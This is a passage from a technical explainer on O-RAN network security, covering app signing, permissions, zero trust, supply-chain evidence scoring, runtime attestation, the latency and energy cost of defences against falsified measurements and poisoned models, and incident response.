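| Permissions | The operator chooses the data and commands the app may use | The most the app should be able to reach | Whether the app misuses what it has |
| Update | The new version goes through the same package checks | That it comes from the same supplier | Whether it is as safe as the old one |
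| Removal | The operator revokes certificates, access tokens and identifiers | That the app can no longer log in | Whether its supplier kept copies of data |

The component list, or software bill of materials, is most useful when someone discovers a fault in widely used code. For example, an operator that learns of the buffer overflow in O-RAN SC's message-router library can search its lists for apps that contain the affected version. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's review of its 2025 security work, suppliers must sign the list and send it with every software delivery.

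To sign a package, the supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes, and signs it with a private key. The operator recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the supplier's certificate. The SMO checks that certificate against a root certificate, which must arrive through a separate trusted channel. Otherwise an attacker who replaced the package could replace the root certificate too. The operator then also signs the package, and the platform checks both signatures when it starts the app. The rules also bind each package to one operator, so a validly signed copy meant for another operator's network will not start.

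ETSI's text says that the supplier must "certify" its package, which means testing its own product, for example with vulnerability scans and simulated attacks. The operator must scan for known vulnerabilities, but neither has to observe the app's behaviour over a period of weeks. Riggio recommends a monitored trial period before an app receives its full permissions. He acknowledges that code could stay dormant until the trial ends, so he also wants monitoring to continue afterwards.

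The near-RT RIC can restrict an xApp's permissions by hiding some functions from it, letting it subscribe to data from only certain E2 nodes, and accepting only certain commands from it. The operator has to choose these limits. Version 9.1 recommends, but does not require, that an xApp have only the permissions it needs. Version 14, which the O-RAN ALLIANCE announced in February 2026, strengthened this rule and added expiry dates for authorisations. Expiry dates help because operators tend to grant permissions once and forget them. Riggio recommends a review at least every three months.

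Some checks rely on the app to report on itself. Under version 9.1, an app must compare its own use of computing resources with its quota and send the SMO an alarm if they don't match. The developer of a malicious app would have no reason to include this check. Version 14 added alarms for unusual resource use, which would be far more useful if the platform raised them rather than the app.

In a downgrade attack, an attacker reinstalls an old version of an app that has a known fault but still carries a valid signature. An operator cannot ban all old versions, because it may need to restore one if an update fails. Version 9.1 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security specification only recommends protection against downgrades. Version 15, announced in July 2026, added requirements for preventing unauthorised installation and for handling failed updates and rollbacks.

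An operator that removes an app must document the process, and the rules recommend archiving the software and its data. An archived copy could help investigators. Removal cannot recover data the app has already sent elsewhere, or repair a model trained on figures the app falsified.

### Does O-RAN require signed apps?

The specifications require rApps to be signed, contrary to Riggio's claim. Under Version 9.1, the supplier "shall" sign the package and the SMO "shall" verify it, and "shall" marks a binding requirement in a standard. The section on the non-RT RIC explicitly applies these rules to rApp packages. The O-RAN ALLIANCE had already listed both duties as mandatory in its 2025 security update.

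His wider concern still stands because no rule requires testing thorough enough to find well-hidden code in a signed app. Riggio also points out that operators and suppliers would have to agree on who issues certificates, who can revoke them, and whether one operator accepts another's choices.

Riggio also says that the specifications recommend mutual TLS on R1, in which the rApp and the platform each prove their identity with a certificate, but do not require it for all R1 services. The specification text is inconsistent. The section on R1 says that the interface "shall support" mutual TLS, while a line in the section on the non-RT RIC says that the platform "may support TLS". To comply with both, a platform has to support mutual TLS, which it cannot do without TLS. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 review, which cites version 14, also lists mutual TLS for R1.

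Riggio is therefore wrong about what suppliers must build, but he has a point about what operators must use, because a platform that offers mutual TLS but has it switched off still "supports" it. The rules for xApps are stricter, because their communication with the near-RT RIC's programming interfaces "shall be mutually authenticated". The platform must also authenticate both ends when apps stream data over R1. Ordinary R1 requests lack such a rule, but an operator can require mutual TLS for them in its own configuration.

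### What suppliers build and operators switch on

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's review lists these protections for the four control interfaces:

| Interface | Encryption and protection from changes | Proof of identity | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth |
| R1 | TLS | Mutual TLS | OAuth |
| O1 | TLS | Mutual TLS | NACM, a set of rules on who may read or change each setting |
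| E2 | IPsec | IPsec | None listed |

E2 has no authorisation entry, but the near-RT RIC must check an xApp's permissions before it sends the xApp's command to a base station. The base station depends on the near-RT RIC to do this properly.

Suppliers must build these protections into their products, sign and test their apps, and provide component lists. The operator has to switch the protections on, issue and renew certificates, run its own scans, and decide what each app may do. Managing certificates takes considerable work in a network with many suppliers. Riggio notes that expired certificates have caused significant outages in other cloud systems, so operators need to automate renewal.

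An operator that buys compliant equipment still has security decisions to make, such as what data each app can access. Two operators could buy the same controller and the same rApp, and one could give the rApp access to a single city's load figures while the other gave it every measurement in the country. The controller and rApp would comply with the specifications in both cases.

### The AI requirements and their tests

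The O-RAN ALLIANCE's review lists 14 mandatory AI security measures, which fall into four groups:

- **Data:** secure sourcing, cleaning and transformation of data, and prevention of poisoning.
- **Access:** protection of models from theft and alteration, and authentication and authorisation for AI functions.
- **Methods:** adversarial training, distillation, differential privacy, feature selection, splitting a model into parts, combining several models, and retraining.
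- **Properties:** robustness, explainable decisions, and concealment of a model's energy use and response time, which might reveal something about the model.

Version 14 also added checks on the other software and models that a model depends on, and continuous security monitoring of AI. Version 9.1, ETSI's edition, has no section on AI, so if an operator's contract refers only to that edition, its suppliers may not be required to implement any of the 14 measures.

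None of the 14 appears to have its own security test yet. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's summaries of its February and July 2026 security tests list none for AI. The July additions mainly cover encryption, certificates and the link to the radio unit. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 7 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's specification, which has now reached version 13. Separate R1 tests cover training, deploying and finding models, but they check whether these services work and can communicate with other suppliers' products. A model's integrity may be tested indirectly if the supplier ships the model inside a signed app package.

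Many of the measures would be hard to test as written. "Adversarial training", for example, doesn't specify which attacks a model must withstand or how accurate it must remain. The black-box attack by Gajjar and colleagues got past both adversarial training and distillation, so an app could use both methods and still be easy to mislead. A useful test would specify the attacker's access, the largest permitted change to the data, and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Some measures also don't apply to apps that follow fixed rules instead of using a trained model.

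### What zero trust changes

Older networks often trusted any software running inside the operator's systems. Under zero trust, every request must include proof of the sender's identity, wherever it comes from, and the sender gets only the access it needs, for a limited time. The O-RAN ALLIANCE follows NIST's version, whose seven principles include deciding access anew for each session and monitoring every resource.

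Suppose an energy-saving rApp in one city requests handover records from cells in another. A system that trusts apps by location would supply the records because the rApp runs on the operator's own platform. A zero-trust system would first check the rApp's certificate, then check that it has unexpired permission for handover records from those cells.

Chiu (2026), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications*, suggests that the operator's trust policies would usually sit in the SMO and non-RT RIC, while the gateways to the programming interfaces, the cloud platform and the software that manages apps would enforce them. This limits what a hijacked app can reach, but it makes the SMO even more valuable to an attacker, who could change the rules there. It also does little against an app that uses its own identity and permissions to send biased policies.

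In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE announced that its security specifications had reached "Initial", the second of four levels in a zero-trust model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The rating applies only to the specifications, and an operator's network could fall short of that level if the operator leaves protections off.

The same announcement says that contextual information beyond identity is outside the scope of the specifications. A compliant system can therefore give an app access without considering whether the app has started to behave oddly. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) argues that access should depend on the requester's health and context, for users' traffic as well as control messages. It proposes using controllers such as the near-RT RIC to enforce these rules. That could stop a compromised device sooner, but it would also give an attacker who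 took over the near-RT RIC more power to misuse.

### Scoring the evidence behind an app

An operator may receive a signature, a component list and several test reports but have no clear rule for deciding whether they are enough. Chiu proposes a 0-to-3 scale for three kinds of evidence, including provenance, which is a signed record of which system built the app and from what source code.

| Level | How the supplier develops software | Component list | Provenance and release |
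|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Occasional reviews | None required | Unsigned or impossible to verify |
| 1 | Documented process and basic review | Standard format and basic scan | Signed, with version labels that cannot be reassigned |
| 2 | Protected build and release systems | Approved components only, with monitoring | Controlled build with a verifiable record |
| 3 | Separate people for separate duties, and hardened build machines | Explanations of known vulnerabilities or exceptions | Hardened build and protection against downgrades |

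An app's overall level is the lowest of its three scores:

*L* = min(*D*, *C*, *P*)

Here *D* is the score for development, *C* for the component list and *P* for provenance. The operator sets a required level *R* and admits the app only if its overall level *L* ≥ *R*. An app with scores of 3, 1 and 3 has an overall level of 1, so excellent build security cannot make up for a poor component list. An operator might require level 2 for an xApp that orders handovers and accept level 1 for an app in a laboratory. Software could check the evidence and accept the app, block it, or refer it to a person.

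In one of Chiu's three cases, an attacker publishes a tampered update under a genuine version label. Level 2 blocks the update if the signer or the build record differs from what the operator expects. Level 2 might not help if the attacker had inserted the change into the supplier's genuine source code, because the supplier's normal system would then build and sign the app.

In another case, a supplier's build system picks up a malicious outside package with the same name as one of the supplier's internal components. The component list can reveal this if the operator compares it with a list of approved sources. In the third case, an employee of the operator gives an xApp excessive permissions. None of the three scores covers the operator's own decisions, so Chiu's design checks permissions and approvals separately.

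Chiu has not tried the scheme on real apps, so no one knows how long the checks would take, how often they would reject good apps, or whether two reviewers would give the same app the same score. The scheme is also better at finding careless suppliers than dishonest ones. A company that wrote a malicious app could still use hardened build machines and provide a complete component list and an accurate build record.

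### Checking an app while it runs

A signature check when an app starts cannot detect an intruder who alters the app later. WG11's documents describe this threat, and one of its studies suggests comparing hashes while the app runs, but it gives no working method because of doubts about feasibility. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin et al., 2026) proposes one. Two members of the team manage the design of RIC products at Nokia, so the company has an interest in the idea.

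Attestation checks that running software still matches a trusted reference copy. In their prototype, the near-RT RIC checks an xApp as follows:

1. The controller sends the xApp a challenge containing a new value, called a seed.
2. A small agent inside the xApp combines the seed with the program code in memory and computes a hash.
3. The xApp returns the hash.
4. The controller does the same calculation on its reference copy and compares the results.

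The xApp passes if

*H*(*s*, *C*) = *H*(*s*, *C*₀)

where *H* is the hash function, *s* is the seed, *C* is the running code and *C*₀ is the reference copy. Because the seed changes each time, a hijacked xApp cannot pass by repeating an old answer. Each check took less than 40 milliseconds.

The prototype detected changes to the xApp's existing code and new code that an attacker had injected into the executable memory it measures. It missed changes elsewhere, including in memory that the app can write to, which it ignores because the contents change during normal operation. This is a serious gap for apps that use machine learning, because if an xApp keeps its model in writable memory, an altered model would escape the check. Checking that memory too would cause false alarms whenever a model legitimately learned something new. The researchers tested one small xApp on FlexRIC and did not test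 an rApp, though they expect the slower control loop to be easier.

The result of the check is only as reliable as the controller that runs it. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the platform, the checking software and the reference copies are all trustworthy. An intruder who controlled the platform could falsify the result. Special security chips could make the check more reliable, but operators cannot assume that every ordinary server has one. The operator must also replace the reference copy after each approved update, or a legitimate app will fail the check.

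Attestation cannot catch an app that was already malicious when the operator approved it. The reference copy comes from the approved version, so it contains the same hidden code or backdoored model as the running app, and the hashes match. The researchers explicitly limit their threat model to attackers who compromise an app after onboarding.

If an app fails the check, the controller could reduce its permissions, isolate it, or shut it down, following a policy from the SMO. The right response depends on what the app does. Stopping an energy-saving app may only raise the electricity bill for a night, but stopping one that steers traffic could slow service for many users. O-RAN has not yet standardised when to use each response.

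### Certification has started with the radio unit

The GSMA, the mobile operators' industry association, has a security assurance scheme, NESAS, for network equipment. The O-RAN ALLIANCE is working with the GSMA so that independent testers can certify O-RAN products. Each type of product has a security assurance specification, which lists the requirements and tests that apply to it.

In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE published the first of these specifications, for the radio unit, and introduced the matching certificate. Its plans for 2026 also included specifications for the distributed unit and the SMO, but did not mention the near-RT RIC, xApps or rApps. Certifying an SMO would only show that the platform had passed its tests, so the operator would still have to judge every rApp it installed there.

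Riggio wants certification for rApps themselves, including code analysis and trials in an isolated environment. To limit the burden, he would require full certification for rApps that can write A1 policies and a lighter check for those that only read data. This makes sense for protecting service, but read-only apps can still leak subscribers' data, so the lighter check should cover what an app does with the data it receives. Apps are also updated frequently, and a certificate for one version proves little about the next. Riggio expects certification to slow releases.

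### Who answers for a faulty app?

The security requirements divide the work of preventing and repairing faults but do not specify who pays for the damage. The supplier must accept reports of vulnerabilities and fix those the operator finds in testing. Version 9.1 sets no deadline and states only that security updates "should be available in a timely manner".

This duty may also be too narrow for learned apps. An xApp that regularly sends phones to crowded cells may have a poor model and no security vulnerability at all. Responsibility depends on the kind of failure:

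| Failure | Supplier's part | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| The app contains a library with a known fault | Must fix it | Should have found it in a scan |
| Someone altered the package after the supplier signed it | Little, if its signing key was safe | Its SMO should have rejected the package |
| A hijacked app copies data it did not need | May have left the weakness that let the intruder in | Granted the excessive permission |
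| An honest app acts on false figures from another company's cell | May have failed to check the figures | Chose to connect the two |

Subscribers are likely to complain to the operator in all four cases. Riggio writes that operators bear the operational and reputational consequences, and advises them to use their purchasing power to demand better security before the standards require it. A contract could set deadlines for repairs and specify who pays for an outage. It could also require build records from the supplier, which would help show whether a fault was introduced before or after delivery.

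Such a contract is easier to get from a direct supplier than through an app marketplace. Riggio notes that the usual rules for software supply chains rely on procurement contracts that may not exist between rApp developers, marketplaces and operators. An operator that buys from a marketplace may need a separate agreement with the developer before installing the app.

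## Can defences work within the time limits of the control loops?

Most defences can work within a one-second loop, but many are too slow for a 10-millisecond loop, the short end of the near-RT RIC's range. Encrypting E2 adds well under a millisecond per message, but a set of checks on incoming data delayed decisions by almost 80 milliseconds in a test with 500 phones. Stealthy attacks take much longer to detect. Two detection methods for the non-real-time loop need about three minutes of data, and the network keeps carrying out bad decisions in the meantime.

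### Where the time in a loop goes

One pass through a control loop has six parts, and its total time is their sum:

*T* = *T*(measure) + *T*(transport) + *T*(check) + *T*(infer) + *T*(command) + *T*(effect)

The base station measures the network and sends a report to the controller. Security software checks the report before the model makes a decision. The model's command then travels back to the base station, and the network takes time to respond. Only the KPMs show whether the command worked. *SoK* (2026), a review of decision software in network control loops, points out that a later change in KPMs is a separate event from the base station's acknowledgement of the command.

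Transport alone can take up much of a short control loop. *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026), which proposes adding radar-like sensing to O-RAN, describes a test with reports every 10 milliseconds. A report took a median of 3.9 milliseconds to arrive and a command took 0.7 milliseconds. The median total of 4.6 milliseconds leaves about 5.4 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond loop for everything else. One report in 20 took more than 10.2 milliseconds, so those loops would have run late even without security checks.

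*RIS Control through the Lens of Stochastic Network Calculus* (2026), which concerns surfaces that redirect radio signals, allows 30 to 150 milliseconds for an xApp to run and the base station to apply the xApp's decision. These figures are estimates, but they suggest that some near-real-time loops will take closer to 100 milliseconds than 10.

A defence can cost time in two ways. A check in the loop's path delays every decision, including those made when nobody is attacking. A monitor that runs beside the loop delays nothing, but the network acts on bad decisions until the monitor raises an alarm:

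bad decisions before the alarm ≈ detection time / loop time

If detection takes 5 seconds, a one-second loop makes about five bad decisions and a 10-millisecond loop makes about 500.

### The cost of encrypting E2

Encryption adds delay to the control loop because both ends must process every message. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, an early study from 2023, measured at most 50 microseconds of added processing per message with IPsec, or half a percent of a 10-millisecond loop. IPsec also added at least 57 bytes to each packet, which more than doubled the size of some very short ones.

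The researchers found that processing power was the main limit on throughput. The slowest encryption method carried about 505 megabits per second before the processor was fully loaded, and the fastest, AES-GCM, carried 1,370. Longer keys made almost no difference to speed, so they recommended the longest.

E2 carried much less traffic than that, averaging 3.5 megabits per second with ten phones and reports every 250 milliseconds. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of phones, the slowest method could handle about 1,400 phones and AES-GCM about 3,900. But a base station also needs its processor for radio work, so an operator would have to leave plenty of spare capacity. Reporting every 333 milliseconds reduced the traffic by a quarter, but the data was older.

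*Towards Quantum-Safe O-RAN* (Perera, Mackay and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger delay, with IPsec raising the average latency between two virtual machines from 125 to 290 microseconds. The hardware and method differed from the 2023 study's, so the two results don't show that encryption has become slower. Even if a report and a command each took an extra 165 microseconds, the added delay would total about 3% of a 10-millisecond loop.

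In tests, a newer way of agreeing on encryption keys, designed to resist future quantum computers, added 3 to 5 milliseconds. This delay occurs only when the two ends set up the connection, because later messages use the same kind of encryption as before.

Perera and colleagues conclude that xApps ran stably with the new method. The only xApp timing they report is the roughly two seconds between an xApp's launch and its first packet, which was the same in each configuration. They used no radio equipment and did not time a complete control loop. Still, the delays measured for individual messages are so small that they are good evidence that encryption adds little delay to the loop.

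### When E2 messages arrive late

Encryption does not stop an attacker from delaying messages. *C-RE-ACT* (Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who cannot read E2 traffic but can slow it down or cause some of it to be lost. The attacker keeps the disruption mild so that engineers will treat it as an ordinary fault. E2 automatically resends lost messages, which can hide the early signs of an attack.

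The same delay matters more in a faster loop. An extra 10 milliseconds adds 1% to a one-second loop but doubles a 10-millisecond one. Longer delays make the data misleading. A car on a motorway travels about 150 metres in 5 seconds, so if signal readings from a phone in the car reach an xApp 5 seconds late, the xApp could choose a cell the car has already passed. An xApp could reject old reports, but it would then need a safe way to act without them.

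According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the experiments in *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* showed in 2024 that delayed and lost E2 messages disrupt running xApps, but did not test a remedy. Drawing on the same study, *DAST* (Spinelli, Municio and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack that floods E2 typically also affects the links between the central and distributed units within seconds. Even moderate delays on the link that carries control messages between these units can break the connection and cut off phones.

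### Three checks in the near-RT RIC

In December 2025, Alimohammadi and colleagues published the fullest test of defences inside the fast loop. Their framework has three modules, which check messages, measurements and xApps. They ran it on FlexRIC, with a commercial emulator in place of base stations and phones.

| Module | In the loop's path? | Detected in tests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
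| Message inspector | Yes | 100% of planted attack patterns | 0.13 milliseconds per report on average |
| Detector of falsified KPMs | Yes, for xApps that use the checked data | 98.0% to 99.4% of falsified records | 0.15 milliseconds per record |
| xApp attestation | No | Every alteration tried | About 6 milliseconds for an 8.5-megabyte xApp |

**The message inspector** searches each incoming E2 message for patterns from 100 known attacks. In the test, two of the four E2 nodes were malicious, and half their messages contained one of these patterns. The inspector's perfect score was expected because it already had every pattern it needed to find. It would miss a new attack or a reworded version of an old one. Messages that set up a new connection took much longer to inspect, up to 67 milliseconds, but E2 nodes send them only when they start or restart.

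**The KPM detector** is an xApp that uses a neural network to check ten successive records for unusual changes. In the test, three emulated base stations served 50 phones, and each phone's record contained six KPMs, such as throughput and the number of packets sent. The attacker altered the reports in transit, multiplying some phones' readings by 1.2 to 1.5. The detector wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of genuine records.

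Even that small error rate would produce 180 to 360 false alarms an hour with 500 phones each reporting once a second. At the lowest detection rate, the detector would also miss about one falsified record in 50.

The detector's training data included the same kind of attacks as the test data. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could miss slow, subtle changes, and that unfamiliar but legitimate conditions could cause more false alarms. They also tried three other types of neural network. The fastest took 0.05 milliseconds per record but produced more false alarms.

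**Attestation**, which compares an xApp's running code with a trusted copy, ran every 5 seconds. An altered xApp could therefore act for up to about 5 seconds before the next check. Checking more often would shorten that period but use more processing time. The time per check grew in proportion to the size of the xApp, and the first check of each xApp was slower because the controller had to load the trusted copy from disk.

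All three modules depend on a trustworthy RIC platform, and the KPM detector is designed to catch only data falsified before they enter the controller. If a malicious xApp can write to the shared data layer, it can alter measurements after the detector has checked them. The framework therefore complements but cannot replace strict write permissions.

### What an 80-millisecond delay means

In a combined test, an xApp that detects sudden surges in handovers ran for 100 one-second loops with and without the defences. The researchers repeated the test ten times and measured how much the inspector and the KPM detector delayed the xApp's data.

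| Phones | Longest delay | Share of a 1-second loop | Share of a 100-millisecond loop | Share of a 10-millisecond loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.1 milliseconds | 0.8% | 8% | 81% |
| 500 | 79.5 milliseconds | 8% | 79% | 795% |

The one-second loop had plenty of idle time, so the xApp still finished before the next loop began. With 500 phones, however, the same delay would fill most of a 100-millisecond loop and last eight times as long as a 10-millisecond one. Even with 50 phones, a 10-millisecond loop would have less than 2 milliseconds left, too little for the 4.6 milliseconds of transport measured in the sensing study. The paper's conclusion that the defences fit near-real-time limits is correct for the one-second loop it tested, but not for the whole near-real-time range.

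Nearly all the delay comes from the KPM detector, and that delay grows with the number of phones. At 0.15 milliseconds per record, 500 records take 75 milliseconds, close to the measured average of 74. At that rate, records from about 6,700 phones would take a second to process. One near-RT RIC can control many cells, so a busy city could reach that number. An operator could use the faster neural network, add processors, or divide the phones among several detectors.

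Alimohammadi and colleagues would let the most time-sensitive xApps read measurements directly, without waiting for the detector. This keeps those xApps on time but leaves them unprotected against falsified KPMs, even though their mistakes take effect soonest. The short loop does not stop a cell from sending false reports that it prepared in advance.

An operator could keep a simpler check in the direct path, such as rejecting readings that change faster than is physically possible. This would take far less time than running a neural network, but it would miss false values that are plausible.

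### Minutes to notice a biased policy

The slow loop has time to check each decision thoroughly, but a small bias may not be visible in any single one. In Riggio's policy experiment, a monitor needed 200 policies, or 3.3 minutes at one per second, to detect a moderate bias reliably.

During those minutes the near-RT RIC carries out the policies, and the affected slice gets worse service. An xApp that makes ten decisions a second would make 2,000 under biased policies. Riggio considers this delay unavoidable for any monitor that compares statistical patterns, because a shorter window contains less evidence. Tighter permissions can limit which settings an app can bias in the meantime. Riggio suggests that a quick consistency check on each policy might remove the delay, but leaves it to future work.

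The delay depends on how often the app acts:

detection time = policies needed × time between policies

An rApp that makes a decision every 15 minutes, like the energy-saving rApp in the evasion experiments, would need 50 hours to produce 200 decisions, so its operator would need other evidence, such as complaints or a sudden drop in throughput. The monitor's windows also do not overlap, so if a bias starts halfway through one, the first fully biased window ends 5 minutes after the bias starts.

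A day contains 432 windows of 200 seconds, so even Riggio's false-alarm rate of less than 1% could mean about four false alarms a day for each app. He warns that too many false alarms would make staff stop trusting the monitor.

### Watching several interfaces at once

Spinelli and colleagues built DAST to detect attacks that spread between interfaces. It uses a general-purpose AI model that can read both text and images. The model first describes graphs of the traffic on A1, E2 and the two links between the central and distributed units, then compares these descriptions with written information on how each interface normally behaves. Finally, it examines detailed images of the suspicious measurements to estimate when the problem began and ended.

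DAST works on windows of about 200 seconds and would run as an rApp. Spinelli and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool because it is too slow to stop an attack within the fast loop.

The tests of DAST used a small radio network with two phones and traffic patterns recorded from a commercial network. Packets were delayed or dropped on one interface at a time, and DAST then ran three times on each of 354 recordings. It scored 0.911 on the F1 measure, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The best competing method scored 0.500. Without the written information about O-RAN, DAST scored 0.652.

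| Where the attack occurred | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|
| A1 | 11% |
| E2 | 12% |
| User traffic between central and distributed units | 17% |
| Control messages between central and distributed units | 32% |

An alarm counted as a detection only if it covered at least 70% of the attack's duration and did not extend far beyond it, so some attacks scored as missed may have triggered an alarm with inaccurate times.

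False alarms are a bigger problem. DAST raised a false alarm in 9 of the 57 runs without an attack (15.8%). At that rate, it would raise about 68 false alarms a day if it examined one window after another. The overall score barely reflects these errors because about 95% of the test runs contained an attack, whereas almost every window in a real network would be normal.

The chance that an alarm is genuine is

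*P* = *rd* / [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

where *r* is the share of windows that contain an attack, *d* is the share of attacks detected, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that one window in 1,000 contains an attack. With DAST's detection rate of about 84%, only about one alarm in 190 would be genuine. Spinelli and colleagues consider the false-alarm rate acceptable because DAST sends its reports to people or other software for review, but a team would struggle to investigate 68 reports a day from one small part of a network.

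### The energy cost of a defence

A defence also uses electricity, which matters for apps meant to save it. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, published in August 2026, measured the energy use of a defence against poisoned training data. The defence splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs, so poisoned records affect only some of the models.

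Training with 500 parts used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of more than 10%. Accuracy was also lower, at about 50% compared with about 80%, because each model in the larger group had too little data to learn from. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, since the software processed poisoned and clean records in the same way.

The 10% is the difference between two versions of the defence, so it does not show how much more energy a defended model uses than an undefended one. The researchers trained the models on a standard collection of small photographs, not network data. A network model might need much less energy per training run, but an operator would use that energy again each time it retrained the model.

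This defence could also slow decisions. All 15 models must finish before the software can combine their outputs, so the operator needs either more time or enough hardware to run the models in parallel. The researchers did not test response times and noted that few defences against poisoning work quickly.

### What to do after an alarm

Salvat Lozano and colleagues report that the O-RAN ALLIANCE has not standardised a process for responding to incidents, and they adapt a general one from NIST. Staff first decide how serious the problem is and which team should handle it. That team isolates the affected parts, removes the cause, restores service and reviews what happened. Removing the cause can mean undoing a recent policy or reinstalling an app from a copy known to be good.

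C-RE-ACT helps staff locate problems. In 280 experiments on a physical test network, it identified the location of the problem 96% of the time and its type (delay or loss) 90% of the time. It does not determine whether the cause is an attack or a fault. Every experiment involved an attack, so it is unclear how well the system would handle ordinary congestion or a bad software update.

This process is too slow for the fast loop, so the operator must choose some responses in advance. Software by Alimohammadi and colleagues matches the response to the evidence. It can discard a suspicious reading, block an E2 node that sends very abnormal data, or revoke an xApp's permission to issue commands.

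These responses differ greatly in how much disruption a false alarm would cause. Discarding one phone's reading usually makes an xApp wait a second for the next one. Blocking an E2 node cuts the controller off from every phone the node serves. The researchers did not test this response, because blocking the malicious nodes would have ended the experiment within seconds. Attackers could also exploit automatic blocking by falsifying a healthy cell's reports so that the controller blocks it.

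An operator can compare the costs with a simple rule. Blocking is worthwhile if

*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

where *P* is the chance that the alarm is genuine, *H* is the harm that blocking would prevent, and *C* is the cost of blocking something harmless. If only one alarm in 190 is genuine, as in the example above, the harm must be at least 189 times the cost. An operator should not block a cell on that evidence, but could reasonably save its logs and run a second test. A failed attestation check is much stronger evidence, provided the operator has updated the reference copy.

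Falling back to fixed rules is often safer than leaving nothing in control. Base stations can serve phones without the near-RT RIC, and an operator can prepare a simple rule for each app it might have to stop. But stopping an app does not undo its last command, so the fallback must also wake a busy cell that an energy-saving app has put to sleep, or restore an earlier setting if an app has moved a slice's capacity elsewhere.

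The fallback should also stay in place for some minimum time. If false alarms keep switching an app off and on, phones may move back and forth between cells, and the defence itself will make service unstable. Before restoring the app, the operator should check new KPMs from a source the suspected attacker does not control, because a compromised cell could falsely report normal values.
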